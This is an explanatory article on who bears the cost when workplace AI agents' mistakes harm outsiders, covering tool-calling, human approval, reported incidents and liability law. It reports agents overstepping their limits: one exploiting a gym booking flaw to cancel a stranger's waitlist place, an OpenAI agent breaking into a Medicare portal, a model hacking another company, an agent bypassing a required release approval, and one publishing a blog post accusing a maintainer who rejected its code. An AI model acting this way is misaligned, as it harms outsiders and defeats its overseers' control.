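# Who bears the cost when a workplace AI agent's mistake harms an outsider

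## What is a workplace AI agent, and how can its mistakes reach outsiders?

A workplace AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a business by using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. It relies on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. A chatbot built on such a model can draft a letter, but an agent can also send it. Businesses use agents to answer customers, book appointments, update records and write software. Some of the agents' mistakes harm only the business, but others harm customers, patients, tenants or strangers, who had no say in the choice of agent and often cannot see that anything has gone wrong. Whether those people get their money back depends partly on the law and partly on whether anyone notices the error.

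There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for businesses from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The tools are the important part for outsiders, because an agent's plan can't harm them unless it is carried out.

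### From instruction to action

Suppose a clerk at a letting agency types "send Ms Novak her deposit receipt". The application passes that sentence to the model with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one needs. The model replies with a structured request, for instance to search the tenant database for "Novak". The application's code, rather than the model, runs the search and returns the result. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* and OpenAI's *Function calling* both describe this process. The model then uses the database row to make a second request, this time to the email tool, with an address, a message and an attachment. The code sends the email, and the model reports that the job is done.

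The errors IMDA lists include calling a tool that does not exist, calling the wrong tool, and calling the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a missing tool will usually fail. Wrong input is more dangerous because the call can still succeed. If the agency has two tenants called Novak and the model picks the wrong row, the email software sends the message to the wrong tenant and records a successful delivery.

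The software can stop and ask a person before it carries out the model's request. IMDA describes four arrangements, in which a person approves every action, only significant ones such as any payment, only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount, or none, perhaps with an audit afterwards. It lists sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data among the irreversible actions for which a business should consider requiring approval. Products use different arrangements, and the recipient of an email cannot tell which one the sender's agent uses. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the French company's workplace agent asks before it sends, posts, changes or deletes anything in an external system. According to Oracle's *Add Email Tool*, the person who sets up the tool chooses whether to require human approval.

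Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software. Of these, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is usually easy to undo, so the irreversible share is presumably much higher for an agent whose job is correspondence. The 73% covers all calls, and the rate among the irreversible ones could be higher or lower. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls and could not see any human review that happened later. The data run only to early 2026.

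People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That approach may be sensible for code, but it works badly for email because nobody can interrupt a message that has already been sent.

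Human approval doesn't catch every mistake. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. It suggests that businesses track how often reviewers overrule the agent, since a very low rate may mean they are approving actions without checking them. Even an attentive reviewer sees only what the approval screen shows, so they can miss a stranger's receipt attached to a correctly addressed email if they don't open the attachment.

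### The parties

The model developer trains the language model. The vendor builds an agent around it by adding instructions, tools and safeguards, then supplies the agent to the deployer, the business that uses it. An employee of the deployer gives the agent its tasks and may approve its steps. An outsider, which lawyers call a "third party", is any person or organisation that is affected by the agent's action and neither runs the agent nor works for the deployer. Customers count as outsiders here although, unlike strangers, they often have a contract with the deployer.

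Official terms for these roles differ slightly. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that draws on a working group of Singapore's legal community, calls the vendor a "system provider" and the employee an "end user", and puts the companies that supply tools and platforms in separate categories. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, which correspond to model developer, vendor and deployer. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a business that builds its own agent is also the vendor, so it has no separate vendor to share the cost of a mistake.

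Control over the agent decreases along this chain. The working group lists the model developer as choosing the training data and running safety tests, but not controlling how anyone uses the model. The deployer sets which data the agent can reach, what it can change or delete, and where a human must approve. The employee words the task. The group lists outsiders as having "limited control", and the only error that IMDA can attribute to them is supplying wrong information. Contracts seldom help outsiders, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Ms Novak, for example, cannot sue on a vendor's promise of accuracy to the letting agency. Data protection law depends less on contracts. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or integrate, though it also recognises that it is difficult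 to work out each company's legal role in the chain.

### Five kinds of mistake

Honest mistakes reach outsiders in five main ways. Each has a similar case in which the mistake affects only the business. All the examples are made up.

| Kind of mistake | When it reaches an outsider | When it stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | A clinic's agent sends a patient's appointment letter to a stranger with a similar name | The agent sends a draft budget to the wrong department |
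| Right recipient, someone else's data | A tenant asks for a rent statement and gets the neighbour's | A manager asks for this year's sales figures and gets last year's |
| False information | A shop's agent tells a customer that returns are free for 60 days when the limit is 30 | The agent misstates the stock level and the warehouse orders too much |
| Unwanted action on an outsider's account or system | The agent of a phone company cuts off the wrong subscriber | The agent deletes a folder of the company's own files |
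| Wrong record about a person | A lender's agent marks a repaid debt as unpaid | The agent books an invoice to the wrong cost centre |

IMDA sorts risks by what goes wrong in the agent: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. These categories help a business decide what to guard against, but they don't separate harm to the business from harm to outsiders. Examples of erroneous actions include booking an appointment on the wrong date, which may affect a patient immediately, and writing flawed program code, which may never affect anyone outside the company.

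The same mistake can stay inside the company or reach outsiders, depending on what the agent can access. An agent that can only read internal files can harm outsiders only through an employee who acts on its output. If the agent can also send email, a wrong row in a table can affect an outsider within seconds. Internal errors can also harm outsiders later, as when the warehouse's wrong stock figure leaves customers waiting for goods that do not exist.

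The five kinds differ in who can see them. A subscriber whose phone service stops will complain the same day. A misdirected message goes to the wrong person, or to the right person with someone else's data in it. The recipient sees the error but has usually lost nothing, and the person whose data it contains doesn't see it. False information looks like true information until somebody relies on it, and a wrong record can sit in a database for years before a lender or an employer consults it.

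### Internal and external harm

Internal harm is loss to the deployer, such as wasted staff time or a damaged file. External harm is loss to outsiders, and it still counts as external if the deployer later compensates them.

Internal harm is much easier to manage than harm to outsiders, because the people who suffer it can generally reach the people who can fix it. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The action must be fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. An employee who gets the wrong password can report it, but the neighbour whose rent statement went to the wrong person has no such channel, and a later correction can't make the recipient forget what it said.

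There is some evidence that companies pay more attention to risks that affect them directly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk statements that companies must file with the US securities regulator. In half of the incidents, the company had not named that type of risk beforehand and did not name it in its next filing. Coverage was 67% for system failures, which include errors and attacks and mostly harm the company directly, and 2% for damage to society at large, such as harm to the news media. Some privacy incidents did appear in the filings, and Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the affected people's ability to hold the company to account. The study used publicly recorded incidents involving all kinds of AI, so it gives no error rate for workplace agents. Filings for investors are also supposed to focus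 on what investors care about. Still, the pattern is consistent with companies considering harm to others when outsiders can make them pay for it.

### Where the loss starts

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else. Common-law countries such as England and the United States start from this principle for accidents, and usually require fault before they make one person pay for another's loss. Austria has had the same principle in its civil code since 1812. Under the provision in JUSLINE's *§ 1311 ABGB*, people bear the harm that mere chance does to their body or property, but anyone who caused the accident through fault, or broke a law meant to prevent accidental damage, is liable for the harm. Sieber, in *Schadenersatzrecht*, a set of University of Vienna teaching slides, calls the first half of this provision the basic principle and says that only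 special reasons justify departing from it.

If an outsider harmed by an agent's mistake does nothing, the loss stays with them. To shift it, they generally have to notice it, find out which business caused it, and point to a rule that moves it to someone else. The hardest case arises when everybody took proper care and the agent still caused a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. IMDA's working group left open whether the loss should then stay with the outsider. Some members thought the premise was wrong, since everyone in the industry already knows that agents behave unpredictably, and a company that deploys one might be taken to have accepted that risk.

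### The broker case

In this invented case, an insurance broker uses an outside vendor's agent to email renewal statements to 400 clients. The agent shifts every attachment by one row in the client table, so each client receives another client's statement. Sixty of the statements contain health details. The agent also gives 25 clients the wrong expiry date for their insurance, and one of them, who believes he or she is still covered, suffers an uninsured loss of €9,000. The broker notices the errors after three hours, and its staff spend 30 hours fixing them. Its contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or €6,000. The case doesn't specify the broker's country, so each law discussed below is applied as if the broker were established where that law is in force.

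The attachments went to the right recipients but contained someone else's data, while the expiry dates were false information. Each of the 400 clients has a stranger's statement, and a stranger has theirs. Anyone who opens the attachment has reason to suspect a mistake but can't tell who received their own statement. The 25 clients given the wrong expiry date can't tell from the date itself that it is wrong.

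Before any rule shifts the losses, the broker bears 30 hours of staff time, which would have to cost €300 an hour to equal the €9,000 that one client lost. The clients bear that loss and the exposure of 400 statements, which has no obvious price. If the broker had to compensate the uninsured client in full and the vendor were wholly to blame, the cap on the vendor's liability would still leave the broker €3,000 short, excluding any compensation for the exposed statements.

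## What mistakes have reached outsiders so far, and who paid?

In April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, made a mistake much like the invented broker's. It sent marketing emails that exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers to other customers. An AI tool had written the code that sent them. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, reports that this was the first AI-related data breach reported to Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and that the company was using an AI tool in its operations for the first time.

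### An email to 95,000 customers

An employee asked the tool to write a program that would send a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches, but did not ask it to hide recipients' addresses from one another. The code addressed each message to 1,000 customers at once instead of sending each customer a separate message. According to Chee, the bad code differed from the correct code only in the position of a couple of brackets.

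The employee tested the program before using it but checked only the activity logs, not the content of the test email. A log can show that every message went out as planned even if each one lets the customer see 999 other people's addresses. No supervisor reviewed the work, and the company had no policy on using AI tools.

PDPC said that the tool had not malfunctioned and blamed human error in developing the code. That is partly fair, since the tool did what the prompt asked. But a shop emailing its customers almost never wants them to see each other's addresses, and a good programmer would probably have hidden the addresses without being told. PDPC's finding leaves open how it would treat a company that gave a careful prompt and still got bad code.

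A person ran the program, so this was not strictly an agent's mistake. But a workplace agent with access to the customer list and the mail system could have written the same code and run it immediately. The employee's decision to run the program was the last chance to stop it, much like an approval screen, and the employee missed the error because the logs didn't show it.

The emails went out on 25 April, and PDPC learned of the breach two days later. After confirming the error, Bee Cheng Hiang stopped the mailing, corrected the code and notified all the affected customers. Chee does not report who noticed the problem first. It could easily have been a customer, because the emails went to the same people whose addresses leaked. Unlike the broker's clients, they could see which strangers now had their address.

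The only personal data the emails exposed were email addresses, and PDPC found no evidence that anyone had misused them. A fraudster can make better use of an address if they also know where its owner shops, but customers would struggle to estimate what that risk costs them, or to trace a later scam email back to this mailing.

On 2 September PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from Bee Cheng Hiang. PDPC's *Undertakings* says this lets an organisation that may have broken the data protection law carry out a plan to fix the breach and any wider shortcomings. PDPC considers whether the plan is likely to work and whether the organisation is ready to implement it. Bee Cheng Hiang's plan includes an independent technical review of AI-generated code that involves personal data, test emails to dummy accounts, staff training, and software that blocks a mass email with several addresses in one field.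 The company already required at least two employees to check every bulk email by the time PDPC accepted the undertaking.

PDPC could have imposed a fine of up to S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever was higher. Chee reports no fine and no payment to customers. The company did bear some costs, including the notifications, the repairs and the extra checks on future mailings. The customers whose addresses it had exposed received a notice, but the spending mainly protects people who receive its emails from now on.

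### The same regulator and a human mistake

PDPC had recently dealt with an ordinary misdirected email in much the same way. Its *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd* concerns a company that manages a condominium for its owners. On 7 April 2025 an employee sent an email to the wrong flat owner because the two email addresses were similar. The email and its attachments contained personal data about two other owners, including their names, property address, the last four digits of a bank account number and a record of maintenance payments.

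The recipient, who had already complained that the company would not provide its data protection policies, noticed the mistake and complained to PDPC. A recipient without an existing grievance might have deleted the email, and then the regulator and the two owners might not have heard about it. The company tried to recall the message and failed. PDPC's account does not mention whether anyone told the two owners, and it records no fine or compensation.

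The employee had attended data protection training less than seven weeks before the mistake. PDPC did not consider this enough, because the company had no process for checking addresses before sending and did not protect sensitive attachments with passwords. It wrote that organisations "cannot merely rely on the diligence of individual employees". In its February 2026 undertaking, the company agreed to use passwords, give staff a reminder or checklist about addresses, and review how it handles requests for its policies.

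One breach exposed limited information about 95,000 people, and the other exposed more sensitive information about two. In both cases, PDPC objected that the business had relied on one employee not making a mistake, and accepted a promise to improve. Using AI seems to have made little difference to the outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a policy, but they suggest that a deployer in Singapore should expect PDPC to ask about its checks, whether a person or an agent addressed the email.

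Undertakings also appear to end when the organisation has done what it promised. Jade E-Services Singapore's plan, for example, covered the email addresses of customers who had unsubscribed from its newsletter. PDPC reviewed the completed work and found that the company had complied.

PDPC does fine companies for more serious failures. According to The Star's *Top Singapore law firm fined S$247,000 for data breach* (2026), it fined Rajah & Tann after someone stole the personal data of more than 100,000 people, including bank account and insurance details. The firm's cybersecurity staff had dismissed warnings. The case doesn't show that Bee Cheng Hiang was treated leniently, because it involved theft rather than an honest error, and the data was far more sensitive than a list of email addresses. The fine comes to less than S$2.50 for each person affected, and it goes to the state rather than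 to those people.

### The person at the top of the waitlist

An incident at an Australian gym had only one direct victim, whom nobody seems to have identified. Andrew Bird, head of AI at the software company Affinda, was using the open-source AI agent OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude to book Pilates classes. Fox News reports that the agent first found a way to reserve classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waitlist, he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top.

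The agent found that the booking system did not check whether a user was entitled to cancel somebody else's place. It tested this by removing a stranger from first place on the list, which moved Bird from fourth to third but still left him without a place in the class. When he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

Bird was using the agent for himself, so this too is close to a workplace case but not quite one. The same mistake could happen at work, for instance if a secretary asked an agent to get a manager an earlier appointment at a busy clinic. Bird's request was harmless, and he had not told the agent to remove anyone. But the agent exploited a security weakness, which is why many reports call the episode a cyberattack.

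Bird learned of the cancellation from the agent, then had it draft an email to the company behind the booking software about the flaw. Neither Fox News nor Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that anyone told the person who had been first in line, restored their place or offered them compensation. If that person noticed the cancellation, they would have had little reason to suspect a stranger's AI agent.

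There is some doubt about the story. Information Age reports that members of the public were sceptical because Bird's employer sells AI products to other businesses. The booking software company declined to discuss specific security issues. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the case, but the notice relied on the original ABC News report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

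ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may interact with third-party services or other users. IMDA's guidance for businesses emphasizes actions that are hard to reverse. Either approach would have called for approval of the cancellation, but they can lead to different results. A rule about irreversible actions would not call for approval if an agent changed a stranger's booking and could change it back, although the stranger might miss an appointment before anyone corrected it.

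The loss in this case was tiny, perhaps one Pilates class, and a lawsuit over it would be absurd. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* uses the episode to raise the question of who should pay when the stakes are higher. Its candidates include the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

### Agents run by AI developers

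Companies that train AI models have had similar trouble with their own agents. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, it retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal.

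OpenAI was the developer, vendor and deployer in this case, and it took a long time to notice the intrusion. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a mailbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

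OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government had no such evidence either when the prime minister made the incident public on 24 September, though investigations were continuing. The known cost to the outsider, Services Australia, was therefore mostly the labour of its security staff, who had to verify the report, investigate the portal and strengthen its defences, with some of them working overnight. OpenAI apologised, but neither Coker nor Information Age mentions any offer to pay for that work. The government also ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

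Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in 2026. In Meta's case, according to Information Age, a model hacked another company during testing because a configuration mistake had given it internet access. These agents were operating under unusual conditions, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an office agent sends a letter to the wrong person. But they show that an outsider may wait a long time to learn of an incident, even when the company responsible has excellent engineers and keeps detailed records. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, thinks organisations that use agents internally should assume they can't see such behaviour in real time either, unless they install dedicated monitoring.

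In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first report of a data breach involving an AI agent. The agent had logged in to the reporting organisation's application, searched it for flaws, and gained the ability to modify personal data and read invoices. Constantin (2026) makes clear in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that a third party was using the agent to carry out an attack, so the case is not evidence of who pays when a business's own agent makes a mistake. The AEPD had yet to analyse the organisation's account and warned that a single notification does not show a trend.

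### Why the known cases are a poor sample

None of these incidents involves an office agent that emailed the wrong person on its own, but that doesn't mean such mistakes are rare. Cases mostly become public when somebody can see the mistake and has a reason to report it, and often neither is true of a single misdirected message.

Bee Cheng Hiang's error was visible to everyone it affected, and so was an agent's response to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The blogger cekrem recounts that after Shambaugh rejected the agent's code change, it published a blog post accusing him of discrimination. Shambaugh could read the post and answer it, but a borrower whose lender has wrongly recorded a debt as unpaid has no such post to alert them to the error.

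The law also affects the sample. Companies must report some data breaches to a regulator, under rules that vary by country, but they usually have no equivalent duty when an agent gives a customer the wrong returns policy. Journalists are drawn to novelty, and nearly every case above was described as the first of its kind. A tenth misdirected mailing would get less attention than the first, even if it did more damage.

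Some disclosures may also serve the company or person making them. A story about an agent that finds a way around a booking system is good publicity for someone who sells agents. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the AI developers' announcements could be both responsible disclosure and "highly effective hype marketing". The stories may still be true, but spectacular incidents are more likely to be publicised than dull ones.

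Comparing agents with people is even harder. People misdirect emails often enough that the ICO, the UK regulator, has a category for data emailed to the wrong recipient in its published incident figures, and another for failure to use the "bcc" field, which hides recipients from one another. Bee Cheng Hiang's mailing would fit the second category, but the totals wouldn't show that AI had written the code. The figures also count reported incidents rather than errors per thousand emails. To tell whether an agent makes mistakes less often than the clerk it replaces, a business would need to know how many messages each sent and how many went wrong, including those nobody complained about.

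Missing data could also make businesses look meaner than they are, because a shop that honours its agent's false promise or quietly refunds a customer creates no court case and probably no news story. The public cases can't show what share of harmed outsiders get their money back. The best-known outsider to get money is the passenger in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. A Canadian tribunal awarded him damages after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about a fare. Unlike most people in these cases, he could say how much the mistake had cost him.

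### Who paid

The table leaves out the Spanish breach and the Singapore law firm incident because both were attacks. "None reported" means that the accounts cited above mention no payment, though there may have been a private settlement.

| Incident | Loss to outsiders | Cost to the organisation or user responsible | Payment to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Cheng Hiang: mass email sent by AI-written code | More than 95,000 email addresses exposed | Notifications, corrected code and stricter checks | None reported |
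| Asia Properties: email misdirected by an employee | Personal and payment details of two flat owners exposed | New safeguards for outgoing email | None reported |
| Australian gym: cancellation by a private user's agent | First place on a waitlist | Time spent reporting the flaw | None reported |
| Medicare portal: intrusion by OpenAI's internal agent | Non-public files accessed, and staff time spent investigating | Internal review and a public apology | None reported |

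## When can an outsider make a company pay for an agent's mistake?

An outsider who has no contract with a company can make it pay only if the law holds some person or company responsible for what the software did. Few such disputes have reached the courts. The fullest guidance on English law is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement covers only unintended harm and leaves out data protection, which has its own rules on compensation. It doesn't bind the courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

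### Who answers for software?

Under the English rule of vicarious liability, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. The rule applies only when another person has committed a wrong, and software is not a person in law. The UKJT therefore concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, and any company can be liable for its own carelessness.

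Some outsiders are worse off when an AI agent makes a mistake than when a person makes the same one. Suppose a clerk at a letting agency carelessly sends a tenant's receipt to someone else. If the law compensates the tenant's kind of loss, the agency has to pay, however well it trained the clerk. If an AI agent sends the receipt to the wrong person because it picked the wrong row in a database, there may be no careless employee. The tenant then has to show that the agency was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the AI agent. A business that replaces clerks with AI agents could therefore owe outsiders less even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

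A few organisations can't escape in this way because they owe a "non-delegable duty". An English hospital trust has such a duty to keep its patients safe. If a faulty diagnostic tool from an outside developer harms a patient, the trust may have to pay even if it took all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It can then ask the developer for a contribution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law*, note that such duties are rare and give prisons, care homes and schools as other possible examples. An insurance broker probably owes no such duty when it sends out renewal statements.

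American lawyers also look to agency law, the rules on when a person is legally responsible for someone acting on their behalf. A legal agent has to consent to the role, which software can't do. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the company that deployed the software authorised its conduct. A company might authorise it through a permission setting, or by repeatedly letting the software carry out the same kind of task. The company might also lead outsiders to believe that the software acts on its behalf, or knowingly keep the benefit of something it never authorised, such as an overpayment its software took from a customer.

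These rules of agency law fit promises an agent makes better than they fit its accidental errors. The letting agency authorised its agent to send receipts, but not to send one to the wrong tenant. The email's official appearance does not help the tenant whose receipt was misdirected, because the harm would be the same if the recipient had thought the email was fake. IMDA's working group in Singapore considered agency law briefly, then concentrated on contract and negligence.

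### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, better known by its bill number, AB 316, applies to model developers, vendors and deployers.

AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that there were no examples of defendants succeeding with the defence the bill would bar. It cited Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the Canadian tribunal rejected. The committee also noted that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case.

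Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would keep out any evidence of how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A Californian deployer therefore can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but a good lawyer will often be able to recast that as the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

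English courts would probably reject the same defence even without a statute. Another person's independent act can sometimes break the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the loss. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the UKJT compares autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually don't break the link even if they are deliberate. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

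The outsider still has to find a person or company that was careless, so this conclusion does not make deployers pay for everything their agents foreseeably do. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the conclusion within the discussion of causation, and the panel also accepts that, without fault, the loss generally stays with whoever suffered it.

### Duty of care and purely financial loss

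Negligence is the main claim for an outsider without a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. The duty is easiest to establish when someone is physically injured. For example, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not AI helps to read the scan.

Pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, is harder to recover. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the lost profit on the batches it could not process until the power came back. One reason for the limit is that a single careless act can cost a very large number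 of people money, and English courts are reluctant to make a defendant compensate all of them.

A claimant whose loss is purely financial can usually recover it only if they had a special relationship with the defendant in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* attributes this requirement to the taskforce's January 2026 draft. One of the taskforce's main examples is professionals who use AI in work for a client.

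The limit matters a great deal for workplace agents because they mostly handle messages, records and payments. Suppose Andrew Bird's agent had cancelled someone's stall at a trade fair instead of a spot on a gym waitlist, and the stallholder had lost €2,000 in sales. The stallholder has never dealt with Bird and has suffered no property damage, so a negligence claim against him would probably fail even if he had been careless and the agent's log recorded exactly what happened. A clinic's agent is different because a wrong entry in a patient's record can lead to physical injury.

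Customers are more likely than strangers to recover purely financial losses. Suppose a burst pipe caused the €9,000 loss of the broker's uninsured client. The agent's wrong date may have stopped the client from renewing the insurance in time, but it did not cause the pipe to burst, so the client's claim against the broker is for purely financial loss. Clients rely on brokers, as professionals, for this kind of information, so a court would probably find that the broker had assumed responsibility towards the client. Special rules on false statements would also apply. If the client's tenant had to pay for a hotel during the repairs, the tenant would probably get nothing from the broker in negligence, because the tenant has no such relationship with it.

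Negligence is a poor basis for claims over the 400 exposed statements for another reason. Most of the affected clients have lost no money, and English negligence law does not generally compensate distress that falls short of a psychiatric illness. Data protection law is more useful to them.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that courts should extend negligence to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would help a customer whom an agent had cheated, but it would do little for the victims of ordinary office errors, such as attaching the wrong file, because these resemble carelessness more than fraud.

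### Was the company careless?

An agent's mistake does not by itself prove that the company that deployed it was careless. Courts ask what a reasonable business in the same position would have done, using industry guidance and expert witnesses. According to Mandagere, courts will often need to examine which AI the company deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The UKJT thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new system before using it or fail to oversee its output.

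The broker would have trouble defending itself on the attachments. The agent shifted every one of them, so a staff member who compared a single attachment with the recipient's name would have found the mistake. The wrong expiry dates were harder to catch because they affected only 25 of the 400 clients. Someone who checked 20 random statements against the policy records would have had about a 73% chance of finding at least one wrong date.

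Claimants have more difficulty recovering losses caused by rare mistakes. If the agent had got only one of the 400 statements wrong, the same check of 20 would have had a 5% chance of catching it. The broker could show a court that it had a sensible checking procedure, and the one client affected might have no claim in negligence. As agents improve, more of their remaining mistakes could be of this sort, so outsiders might recover a smaller share of their losses, even though they would suffer fewer of them.

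An agent can get around even a sensible rule. IMDA's working group discussed an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release it without his approval. A claimant might argue that the company should have withheld the technical permission to release software until he approved, instead of relying on the agent to wait.

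Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the UKJT recognises how difficult it can be to monitor a system whose output nobody can fully predict. In some cases, courts may accept that there is a limit to what a professional can reasonably do. In others, they may decide that the professional should not have used AI for the task. Under the first approach, outsiders bear the cost of mistakes that reasonable checks miss.

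The standard will also change over time. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that deploying a fairly autonomous system with limited oversight may look reasonable today but could later count as negligent. The UKJT says a professional may be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it. If agents come to misdirect fewer letters than clerks do, a business that still uses clerks might have to justify that choice.

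### Did the carelessness cause the loss?

The claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is often easy to show. If the broker's staff would have found the shifted attachments by opening one, their failure to open one caused the mailing to go ahead.

An outsider will find it harder to make a company pay when the case depends on how the agent would have behaved with a different setup. Some members of IMDA's group thought it almost impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model, while others thought courts could handle this as they do other complicated evidence. The explanation a model writes for its decision may be wrong. A claimant may also have to pay experts and fight for access to the vendor's code, which makes little sense for a loss of €9,000.

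Experts can sometimes rerun the agent with different inputs or safeguards, as A&O Shearman notes. Suppose they find that the broker's agent shifts attachments in 6% of mailings as the broker set it up, but in only 2% with a clearer instruction. The clearer instruction would prevent two thirds of the errors, so it would probably have prevented this one. If it cut the rate only to 4%, it would prevent one third of the errors, so on those figures alone it probably would not have prevented this one. The claim would then fail, even though the broker's poor instruction had raised the risk by half.

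English courts have relaxed the rule in some cases of this kind. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had been exposed to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure had caused the disease. The court held that it was enough that an employer's carelessness had materially increased the risk. Courts have not yet used this approach outside personal injury, so it may not help someone who has lost money because of an email.

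Missing records don't always defeat a claim either. According to Mandagere, if the defendant's breach made the case hard to prove, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. This might help the broker's client if the broker should have kept the agent's instructions and the version of the client table the agent used, but didn't.

Causation is also hard to prove when several careless companies contribute to the same harm. Suppose three factories carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river, and the waste from any two is enough to poison it. Each can truthfully argue that the river would have been poisonous without its share. English courts can hold a company liable in such cases if its carelessness made a "material contribution" to the damage. They have used this principle mainly for industrial disease and clinical negligence. The UKJT sees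 no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI, and gives an example in which one waste plant is staffed by people and another uses an AI system.

Something similar might happen to the broker's clients. Suppose the vendor carelessly left out a preview screen and the broker carelessly assigned nobody to check previews. The vendor can argue that a preview would have made no difference because nobody would have looked at it, and the broker can argue that a reviewer would have had nothing to look at. If a court accepted both arguments, the clients would lose because two companies had been careless instead of one. The material contribution principle might prevent this, but it doesn't fit the case exactly. Mishcon de Reya describes it as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, and here either company's omission would have been sufficient.

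A court can also reduce the damages if the claimant was partly at fault. The broker's client might receive less if they noticed that the new expiry date contradicted the insurance policy but didn't ask about it. Most outsiders have no opportunity to prevent the mistake, so this should seldom matter.

### What did the company have to foresee?

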